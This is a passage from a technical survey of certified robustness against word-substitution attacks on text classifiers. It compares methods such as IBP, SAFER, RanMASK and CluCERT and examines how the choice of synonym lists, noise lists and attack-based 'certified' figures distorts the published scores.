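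Exposure to more language did help. BERT, which had learned from a large body of text before its sentiment training, scored 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and about 84% on sarcasm. Its accuracy on the standard test set was 90%, about the same as the small networks', so the difference did not show up there. Adding examples of negation to the training data raised the accuracy of an LSTM, one kind of small network, from 48% to 64% on the negation templates, but hardly changed the accuracy of the fully connected networks.

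### Regions around whole sentences

Casadio and colleagues avoid word lists by working with vectors for whole sentences. They generate altered versions of a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and use a sentence encoder to turn the original and the altered versions into vectors. They then draw a box around these vectors, as IBP does around the vectors of synonyms, and a verifier tries to prove that a small classifier outputs the right label everywhere in the box.

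The proof covers only the small classifier, which in the first experiments had two layers and took 30 numbers as input. But the guarantee extends to the whole system, because any sentence that the encoder places inside the box gets the proven label, even if it is longer than the original, passive or in a different word order.

They chose two tasks in which a missed rewording could do harm: recognizing questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and recognizing medical questions. They define "generalisability" as the share of a set of altered sentences that fall inside at least one region. A verifier's success rate can mislead on its own, as the results for a normally trained classifier show. The first two rows use cubes drawn at a fixed distance around each original sentence, with no altered versions.

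| Region | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: altered sentences inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, 0.005 each way | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, 0.05 each way | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around altered versions | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The verifier succeeds on a very high share of the smallest cubes, but those cubes contain almost no altered sentences (10 of 11,209 for the medical questions). Boxes fitted to altered sentences contain at least as many of them as the larger cubes do, and the verifier succeeds on a larger share of the boxes. After training on the boxes and switching to a more precise verifier, Casadio and colleagues could prove 45% of the boxes for robot questions and 82% for medical ones.

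The 47.67% includes sentences in all the boxes, whether or not the proof succeeded, so it is not the share of natural paraphrases that a certificate covers. The altered robot questions in that test also came entirely from mechanical changes, such as typing errors, repeated words and wrong verb forms, as in "Can can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"

Later experiments added rephrasings by the language model Vicuna and counted only the regions the verifier had proved. The best classifiers' regions contained 21.65% of the altered robot questions and 70.6% of the altered medical ones. Vicuna wrote fewer than a third of these sentences, and the rest again came from mechanical changes.

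Casadio and colleagues describe the test sentences as unseen, but many seem to have been used to draw the boxes. They built each of the 989 medical boxes from 16 altered versions of a sentence, which makes 15,824 sentences, close to the 15,530 in the test set. In addition, 70.6% of the test sentences fall inside proved boxes, and 73.5% of the boxes were proved. We would expect these shares to be close if most test sentences had been used to draw a box. If so, the result is little evidence of whether the proved boxes would contain new rephrasings.

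### Wrong sentences inside the regions

A larger region can also take in sentences that belong to another class. Casadio and colleagues measure this with the "embedding error", the share of regions that contain at least one such sentence from a test collection. The error was low, with at most 3 of 3,400 regions affected for robot questions and none of 989 for medical ones. In the worst case, 101 of 40,270 altered sentences from the other class fell inside a proved region. One was "You a chump", altered from "Are you a chump?", and the classifier would treat it as a question about being a robot.

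The measure takes its wrong-class sentences only from texts that were originally in the other class, so it doesn't count a robot question that stopped being one when Vicuna rephrased it. Yet the box must contain that sentence, because Casadio and colleagues drew the box around it.

Two people checked 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. The table shows how often each person said the altered sentence kept its label.

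| Sentences | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, mechanical changes | 88% | 85% |
| Robot questions, rephrased by Vicuna | 78% | 70% |
| Medical questions, mechanical changes | 90% | 98% |
| Medical questions, rephrased by Vicuna | 88% | 74% |

For Vicuna's robot questions, the first annotator judged the label wrong in 20% of cases and was unsure about another 2%. Each box includes up to five of Vicuna's rephrasings. If a fifth of the rephrasings have the wrong label, independently of one another, then $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, of the boxes with five rephrasings contain at least one mislabeled rephrasing. The true share is probably lower, because errors are likely to cluster in sentences that are hard to rephrase, and the two annotators agreed poorly on which labels had changed. But it could still be far above the reported maximum of 0.09%, and a proof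 for a box with a mislabeled rephrasing guarantees the wrong label on that rephrasing.

Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad versions by discarding those whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original. With the smallest encoder, this removed a third of Vicuna's robot questions. They didn't check with human readers whether it removed the right ones, and every encoder kept some versions that people would reject.

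The regions also make the guarantee harder to inspect than one built on fixed word lists. Nobody can list the sentences a region contains, so a user has to run the encoder on each sentence and check where its vector lands. Two rewordings that look equally good to a reader may fall on different sides of the boundary. A user could run this check on each incoming question and treat only those inside a proved region as guaranteed, but couldn't promise beforehand that every polite way of asking "Are you a robot?" will qualify.

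### Guarantees over generated paraphrases

Recent work on language models mostly measures the effect of paraphrases instead of proving anything about a set of them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports a "strict" accuracy, which counts a question only if the model answers all of its paraphrases correctly. This resembles certified accuracy, except that the set of paraphrases is a short list of whole sentences and the researchers test them all.

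Average accuracy can hide these failures. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the original questions correctly, and 73.7% when the answer was chosen by majority vote over each question's paraphrases. The net drop of 2.6 points understates how many questions the model newly got wrong, because the questions it newly got right offset some of them.

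The paraphrases that cause errors tend to differ from the original in ways that word lists can't represent. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) compares paraphrases that lead a question-answering model to a wrong answer with those that don't. The harmful ones are slightly longer on average and have more complex syntax. Both differences are small, and length alone doesn't clearly separate the two groups.

A statistical guarantee is possible without listing the sentences. In conformal prediction, a model outputs a set of possible answers, and the size of the set is calibrated on questions with known answers so that it contains the right answer at a target rate, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adapts the method to reworded questions. With Llama-3.1-8B generating the paraphrases, the sets contained the right answer for 90.6%, 90.7%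 and 89.8% of the fully reworded questions in three benchmarks. A standard scoring rule gave 99.0%, 89.9% and 99.2%. It overshot the target on two benchmarks by giving the user more answers to choose from, which is not an advantage.

This promise is much weaker than a robustness certificate. It applies to the average over many questions, so the model may fail on every paraphrase of one question and still meet the target. It also allows the answer set to change from one wording to the next. The theory assumes that the calibration questions resemble the ones the model will face, so a 90% rate on one generator's paraphrases is not guaranteed for paraphrases written by another generator or by people.

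We can get a statistical guarantee for a single input by sampling from a paraphrase generator and counting the classifier's errors. Suppose we draw 299 paraphrases of one review at random and the classifier gets all of them right. If it were wrong on 1% or more of the generator's paraphrases, the chance of getting all 299 right would be at most $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. So we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on this generator's paraphrases of this review is below 1%. The method also works for paraphrases that are passive, reordered or twice as long as the original.

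But an attacker doesn't draw paraphrases at random, and would look for the remaining 1%. Someone also has to decide the correct label for each of the 299 paraphrases. If we assume that every paraphrase keeps the original label, but the generator changes it as often as Vicuna did on the robot questions, a classifier could pass only by mislabeling those paraphrases, so a perfect classifier would fail.

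## How much of a certified accuracy score comes from the choice of set?

If every substitution set contains only the original word, the only allowed version of each input is the input itself. Certified accuracy then equals ordinary accuracy under interval bound propagation (IBP), because each box shrinks to a point and every correctly labeled input gets a certificate. It is slightly lower under randomized smoothing, where a few correctly labeled inputs get no certificate because the winning vote doesn't exceed the allowance for sampling error.

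Adding words to the lists without changing the classifier cannot raise the share of inputs for which the classifier labels the whole allowed set correctly, because being right on a larger set includes being right on every smaller set inside it. Anyone who wants a higher score can therefore shorten the lists, though the score cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

The best IMDB network of Jia and colleagues labels about 81% of unaltered reviews correctly, which would also be its certified accuracy if each word's list contained only that word. With the real lists, its certified accuracy on 1,000 test reviews is 74.2%, about 7 points lower. Loose bounds account for at most 0.8 points of this drop, because the network's true robust accuracy must lie between 74.2% and the 75.0% it scored on those reviews under attack.

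Word swaps from the same lists reduce accuracy far more in a normally trained network of the same design. It classified 89% of unaltered reviews correctly but only 7.9% under attack, a loss of at least 81 points. Training against the lists prevents most of that loss but lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews by 8 points.

An undefended network's accuracy under word swaps is therefore a useful gauge of how demanding a set is. Huang and colleagues worked with the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of single sentences from film reviews, and checked every combination of up to three swaps from the Paraphrase Database (PPDB). Under these swaps, the accuracy of their normally trained network fell from 84.8% to 69.8%, while training with IBP raised the second figure to 76.5%. The defended scores on SST and IMDB are close, at 76.5% and 74.2%, but the undefended networks scored 69.8% on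 SST and at most 7.9% on IMDB.

When Huang and colleagues allowed up to three typing errors in the same sentences instead, normal training left 10.3%. The largest set of typo versions had 1,436,026 members, compared with 5,136 for synonyms. (The networks differed too, since the one for typos read letters and the one for synonyms read words.)

### How one more word enters the calculation

In IBP, the box at position $i$ runs from $\ell_{ij}$ to $u_{ij}$ in coordinate $j$, where $\phi(w)$ is the vector of word $w$:

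$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j$$

Suppose "film", "movie" and "cinema" have the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in one coordinate. Adding "flick" at 0.4 doesn't widen the box in that coordinate, but adding "picture" at 0.9 more than doubles its width. If the network multiplies this coordinate by −2, and the rest of the review contributes 1.5 to the score for "positive", adding "picture" reduces the lowest possible score from 0.5 to −0.3, and the review is no longer certified.

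Adding a word to the set widens the box only if the word's vector falls outside the box in at least one coordinate, whether or not the word is a good synonym. How much the box widens depends on where the network places that vector, which is only loosely related to whether readers would accept the swap.

The network's word vectors can affect certified accuracy as much as the list does. Jia and colleagues pass ordinary GloVe vectors through an extra layer before drawing the boxes, and training adjusts that layer so that neighbouring words fit into tighter boxes. With the same word lists, their convolutional network reached 72.5% certified accuracy on the development reviews using the full method, but no more than 52.2% when they removed the layer or drew the boxes before it.

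A growth bound matrix, the method of *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, takes the list into account differently. Each entry $M_{ij}$ is an upper limit on how fast output $i$ can change as input coordinate $j$ changes. If a set of swaps moves the input vectors by $\delta$, then

$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

Here a distant substitute counts for more than a near one, and the contributions add up over all the changed words. S-GBT, the 2026 successor by Bouri and colleagues, adds a term for how fast those rates can change.

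### The margin in randomized smoothing

In SAFER, the smoothing method of Ye and colleagues, the certificate covers swaps from a word's synonym list $S_x$, while the random copies draw on a separate noise list $P_x$. The theorem uses the smallest share of the noise list that any synonym has in common with the word:

$$q_x = \min_{x' \in S_x} \frac{|P_x \cap P_{x'}|}{|P_x|}$$

If a word has 100 noise words and the synonym with the least overlap shares 98 of them, $q_x$ is 0.98. (The theorem assumes that a word and its synonyms have noise lists of equal size.) When every word may change, these overlaps determine the margin that the vote must exceed:

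$$\text{share of the correct label} - \text{share of the runner-up} > 2\Big(1 - \prod_i q_{x_i}\Big).$$

With ten such words, the product is $0.98^{10}$, or about 0.82, so the winning label needs a margin of about 0.37. With two labels, it needs about 71% of the vote, including the allowance for sampling error.

The required margin grows quickly with length. With 33 such words, it would have to be 0.97, and the allowance pushes it above 1, which no vote can reach. Yet Ye and colleagues certified more than 80% of a sample of IMDB reviews, which average 215 words. Either few words in a typical review have listed synonyms, or most of the words with synonyms have an overlap of almost exactly 1, as words in a small chained group do.

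As with IBP, only the worst entry counts, so adding a synonym changes $q_x$ only if its overlap is lower than every other synonym's. Ye and colleagues also prove that no formula using only the vote shares can do better, because for any pair of shares, some classifier with those shares reaches the limit. A particular classifier may still be far more robust than the formula guarantees.

### A setting outside the certified set

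The certificate makes no promise about the noise list, but the noise list has a large effect on the score. Ye and colleagues varied its maximum size, $K$, for a convolutional network on IMDB and kept the synonym lists the same:

| Largest noise list, $K$ | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
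| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

The certified scores are almost equal at the two extremes of $K$, 20 and 1,000, but for different reasons. When $K$ is 20, the noise for a word in a large chained group comes only from its 20 closest words. Its synonyms have different closest words, so the overlaps are small and many correct votes lack the margin needed for certification. When $K$ is 1,000, the overlaps are nearly complete, but the random copies contain so many distant words that the classifier misclassifies a third of the reviews.

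Certified accuracy varies by more than 15 points in this table, even though the promise to the user stays the same. A difference that large between two papers is therefore not, by itself, evidence that their synonym lists differ in difficulty.

The rule that longer synonym lists can only lower the score may not hold when the noise lists change too. Ye and colleagues build the noise lists by following chains of synonyms, so lowering the cosine threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 would lengthen the chains and change the noise as well as enlarge the allowed set. This would produce a different voted classifier, and certified accuracy could rise or fall.

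### One method, two scores

The convolutional network of Jia and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 74.2% on IMDB in their own paper and 79.74% in the comparison by Ye and colleagues. Both papers derive their synonym lists from counter-fitted embeddings and allow every word to change at once. Differences between the lists may explain the 5.5-point gap, but these two scores alone don't establish that.

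The lists differ, since only Jia and colleagues describe a cap on the number of neighbours or a filter for context. But Ye and colleagues also retrained the network for 60 passes through the data, whereas Jia and colleagues stopped training when certified accuracy on their development reviews stopped improving. The test reviews were different random samples, of 1,000 and 1,250. Chance alone would usually produce a gap of less than 3.5 points between samples of that size, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The rest could come from the lists, the training or both.

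It is hard to predict from the descriptions which paper's synonym lists should give the higher score, because neither paper's lists always contain the other's. The original paper's language-model filter makes its certified set smaller, which should have raised its score, but it has the lower score. Ye and colleagues don't report the retrained network's accuracy on unaltered reviews, which would show whether it had simply become a better classifier.

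Ye and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 81.16% for SAFER with a convolutional network, using their own synonym lists. That is 1.4 points above the retrained IBP network, a difference of about 18 reviews out of 1,250. Moving IBP, the older method, from one paper's set-up to the other's raised its score by four times that difference.

SAFER's more convincing gain comes from the model. With the same synonym lists, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 82.03% with a network that reads characters and 87.35% with BERT, for which IBP gives no usable bounds. BERT's score is 6 points higher than the convolutional network's, and the synonym lists can't account for any of that difference.

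Ye and colleagues also tested on Amazon product reviews with five possible labels. SAFER certified 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for the method of Jia and colleagues and 12.36% for that of Huang and colleagues. Ye and colleagues describe the improvement as significant. But the most common of five labels must apply to at least 20% of the test reviews, so a program that always gave that label would score at least 20%. Both baselines score lower than that program, and SAFER may not score much higher, so we learn little about any of the three methods by comparing them.

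### The published certificates side by side

The table covers certificates from 2019 to 2026 but does not list every method. "Not given" means the method's description omits the item.

| Method | Words the certificate allows | Cut-off | Filter for context | Words that may change | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2019 | Counter-fitted neighbours | 8 nearest, distance limit not given | Language model, at test time only | All | IMDB | 74.2% certified |
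| The same | The same | The same | The same | All, in the hypothesis | SNLI | 72.7% certified |
| Huang and colleagues, 2019 | PPDB pairs | Size of PPDB not given | Part of speech only | Up to 3 | SST | 76.5%, by checking every combination |
| Ye and colleagues, 2020 | Counter-fitted neighbours | Cosine 0.8 | Not given | All | IMDB | 81.16% certified (convolutional), 87.35% (BERT) |
| Growth bound matrix, July 2025 | Neighbours in "GloVe" space | 8 nearest, distance 0.5 | Not given | All | IMDB | No certified accuracy in the results tables |
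| CluCERT, December 2025 | Any word | None | None on the certified set | A number computed for each input | SST-2, AG News | Average of 1.58 and 3.51 words |
| S-GBT, June 2026 | Neighbours in "GloVe" space | 8 nearest, distance 0.5 | Not given | All | Yahoo! Answers | No certified accuracy in the results tables |

Ranking the percentages would be a mistake because no two papers in the table use the same combination of word source, cut-off, filter, test and kind of score. The only exception is the last method and its predecessor, and neither has a table of certified accuracy.

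A cleaner experiment would certify one trained network under several synonym lists. None of the papers in the table does this. Huang and colleagues come closest. They trained networks with a limit of three swaps and tested them with limits from one to six, and the verified share fell as the limit rose, as it must. But they used the same word lists throughout.

The experiment would take little computation, since Jia and colleagues needed 5 seconds to compute certificates for 1,000 reviews, compared with more than three hours to attack the same reviews. Someone with their trained network could replace the lists with WordNet synonyms, PPDB pairs or a stricter set of neighbours and get each new score almost immediately. Because the network would stay fixed, any difference between the scores would come from the lists, which affect both how many real errors the network makes and how loose the boxes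 are. It would also be worth training a network on each list to see how much of the difference training can remove.

### "Certified" scores that come from attacks

The growth bound matrix paper reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, about 16.7 points above IBP. Those numbers match its results for accuracy under one attack, PSO, which takes its substitutes from the lexical database HowNet. Under that attack, a BiLSTM (a network that reads the text in both directions) got 84.3% with growth bound training and 67.6% with IBP training.

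Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower limit. The growth-bound inequality could produce a certificate for each review, but the results tables contain only attack results.

Measured accuracy also depends on the attack. With growth bound training, a convolutional network got 76.3% under PWWS, which draws on WordNet, 76.6% under the genetic attack, which draws on counter-fitted embeddings, and 84.3% under PSO. The corresponding network with IBP training stayed between 75.9% and 76.0%. These results are the closest these papers come to testing one classifier against several resources. They suggest that changing the resource can shift accuracy by 8 points for one classifier and hardly at all for another, but this evidence is tentative because the attacks also search differently. The paper also specifies eight GloVe neighbours per word without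 explaining whether the attacks had to stay within them.

Bouri and colleagues report a "certified" accuracy of 90.7% for S-GBT on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics, but this number is also accuracy under the PSO attack. Their network classifies only 63.3% of the unaltered questions correctly. Accuracy appears higher under attack because they count only the questions that the network classified correctly beforehand. As a share of all questions, this is 0.633 × 0.907, or about 57%.

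The S-GBT paper compares its 90.7% with 67.3% for growth bound matrices, a gain of 23.4 points. But the 67.3% matches the figure in the earlier growth bound matrices paper, which describes a random sample of test questions without the restriction applied to the 90.7%. If the 67.3% comes from that sample, converting the scores to the same basis puts S-GBT about 10 points behind on this test. It also puts S-GBT behind in all twelve published comparisons between the two methods, though by only 1 to 3 points on IMDB with a BiLSTM.

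In the growth bound matrix paper's comparison of BERT models on IMDB, Text-CRS, a randomized smoothing method from 2024, has 84.4% accuracy under TextFooler, while SAFER has 9.5%. These are also attack results, so they aren't comparable to the certified scores above.

That 9.5% is far below the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues certified with BERT. A valid certificate rules out every successful attack that stays on the list, so the two tests cannot have covered both the same classifier and the same swaps. The most likely explanation is that TextFooler used words outside SAFER's lists. The comparison used TextFooler's default settings, and the released code accepts substitutes down to a cosine of 0.5, well below SAFER's 0.8. The test may also have attacked a single run of the model instead of the vote, or the training may have been very different. If the lists are the main reason, this is the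 most extreme example here of how little a high certified score may promise about words just beyond the threshold.

### Certificates that need no list

Some methods need no synonym set because they allow any replacement, as long as only a few words change. In 2021, Zeng and colleagues introduced RanMASK, which replaces random words with a mask symbol and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on many masked copies. If the changed words are masked, the classifier receives the same input as before, whatever the new words are.

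For a text of $n$ words with $s$ left visible, changing $d$ words can shift a label's share of the vote by at most

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s},$$

which is the chance that at least one changed word is visible. Take a 20-word review with two words visible in each copy. One changed word gives a shift of at most 0.10, three give 0.28 and five give 0.45. With two labels, the winning share has to exceed 0.5 plus the shift, so a 95% vote just covers any change to any five words. (This leaves out sampling error.) If ten of the 20 words were visible, a single change could shift the vote by 0.5, and no vote would be enough.

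The drawback of masking is that the classifier has to judge the review from two words at a time. With the same 95% vote, SAFER would cover changes to 29 words at once if each had an overlap of 0.98, but only for swaps on the synonym lists. Masking covers far fewer changes but places no limit on what each change can be.

When a certificate doesn't depend on a synonym list, nobody can raise its score by choosing convenient synonyms. But it covers only a few changes, and an attacker may make more. In the growth bound matrix paper's comparison, RanMASK, which uses no list, kept 22.0% accuracy on IMDB under the TextFooler attack.

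The set also contains every antonym, so a classifier with such a certificate for "the film was good" must give "the film was bad" the same label, and one of the two labels is wrong. One word often decides the verdict of a short review, so a perfect classifier would have few such certificates for short reviews. It could have more for news topics, since a story about a football match is usually still about one after three of its words change.

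CluCERT, by Wang and colleagues, belongs to this group too, since its synonyms affect only the vote. Wang and colleagues report the average number of changed words that each method can certify, after shortening every input to its most important words:

| | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News (topics) | GSM8K (arithmetic problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
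| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

They plot certified accuracy but don't tabulate it, and readers can't calculate it from the average number of changes that inputs tolerate. An average of 1.5 could mean that half the inputs tolerate three changes and the other half none, or that half tolerate two and the other half one.

Part of CluCERT's lead may come from an estimate in its formula. Wang and colleagues multiply the shift by a factor for how often a visible change affects the prediction, and they approximate this factor by the winning class's share of the vote. In the 20-word example, a 70% vote covers two changed words under the plain formula and three with the factor set at 0.7. The approximation assumes that the prediction is independent of whether a changed word is visible, so robustness to a third changed word isn't proved.

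A certificate that isn't limited to a synonym list also covers word changes that should change the answer. Suppose an arithmetic problem says that Ana has 3 apples and buys 2 more. Changing "3" to "4" changes the right answer from 5 to 6, but a certificate covering any one-word change requires the system to answer 5 both times. Nearly every arithmetic problem contains a number like this, so a system that solved them all correctly would have almost no certificates.

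Wang and colleagues nevertheless report an average of 1.16 certified changes, with a standard deviation 1.07 times that average. A standard inequality then implies that at least 46% of the problems have a certificate for at least one changed word. Either the system would keep its old answer after someone changed a number that matters, or many of these certificates are false. The second is more likely, because CluCERT's way of replacing hidden words breaks an assumption of its proof. The right average on this task is close to zero, but Wang and colleagues present their higher average as greater robustness.
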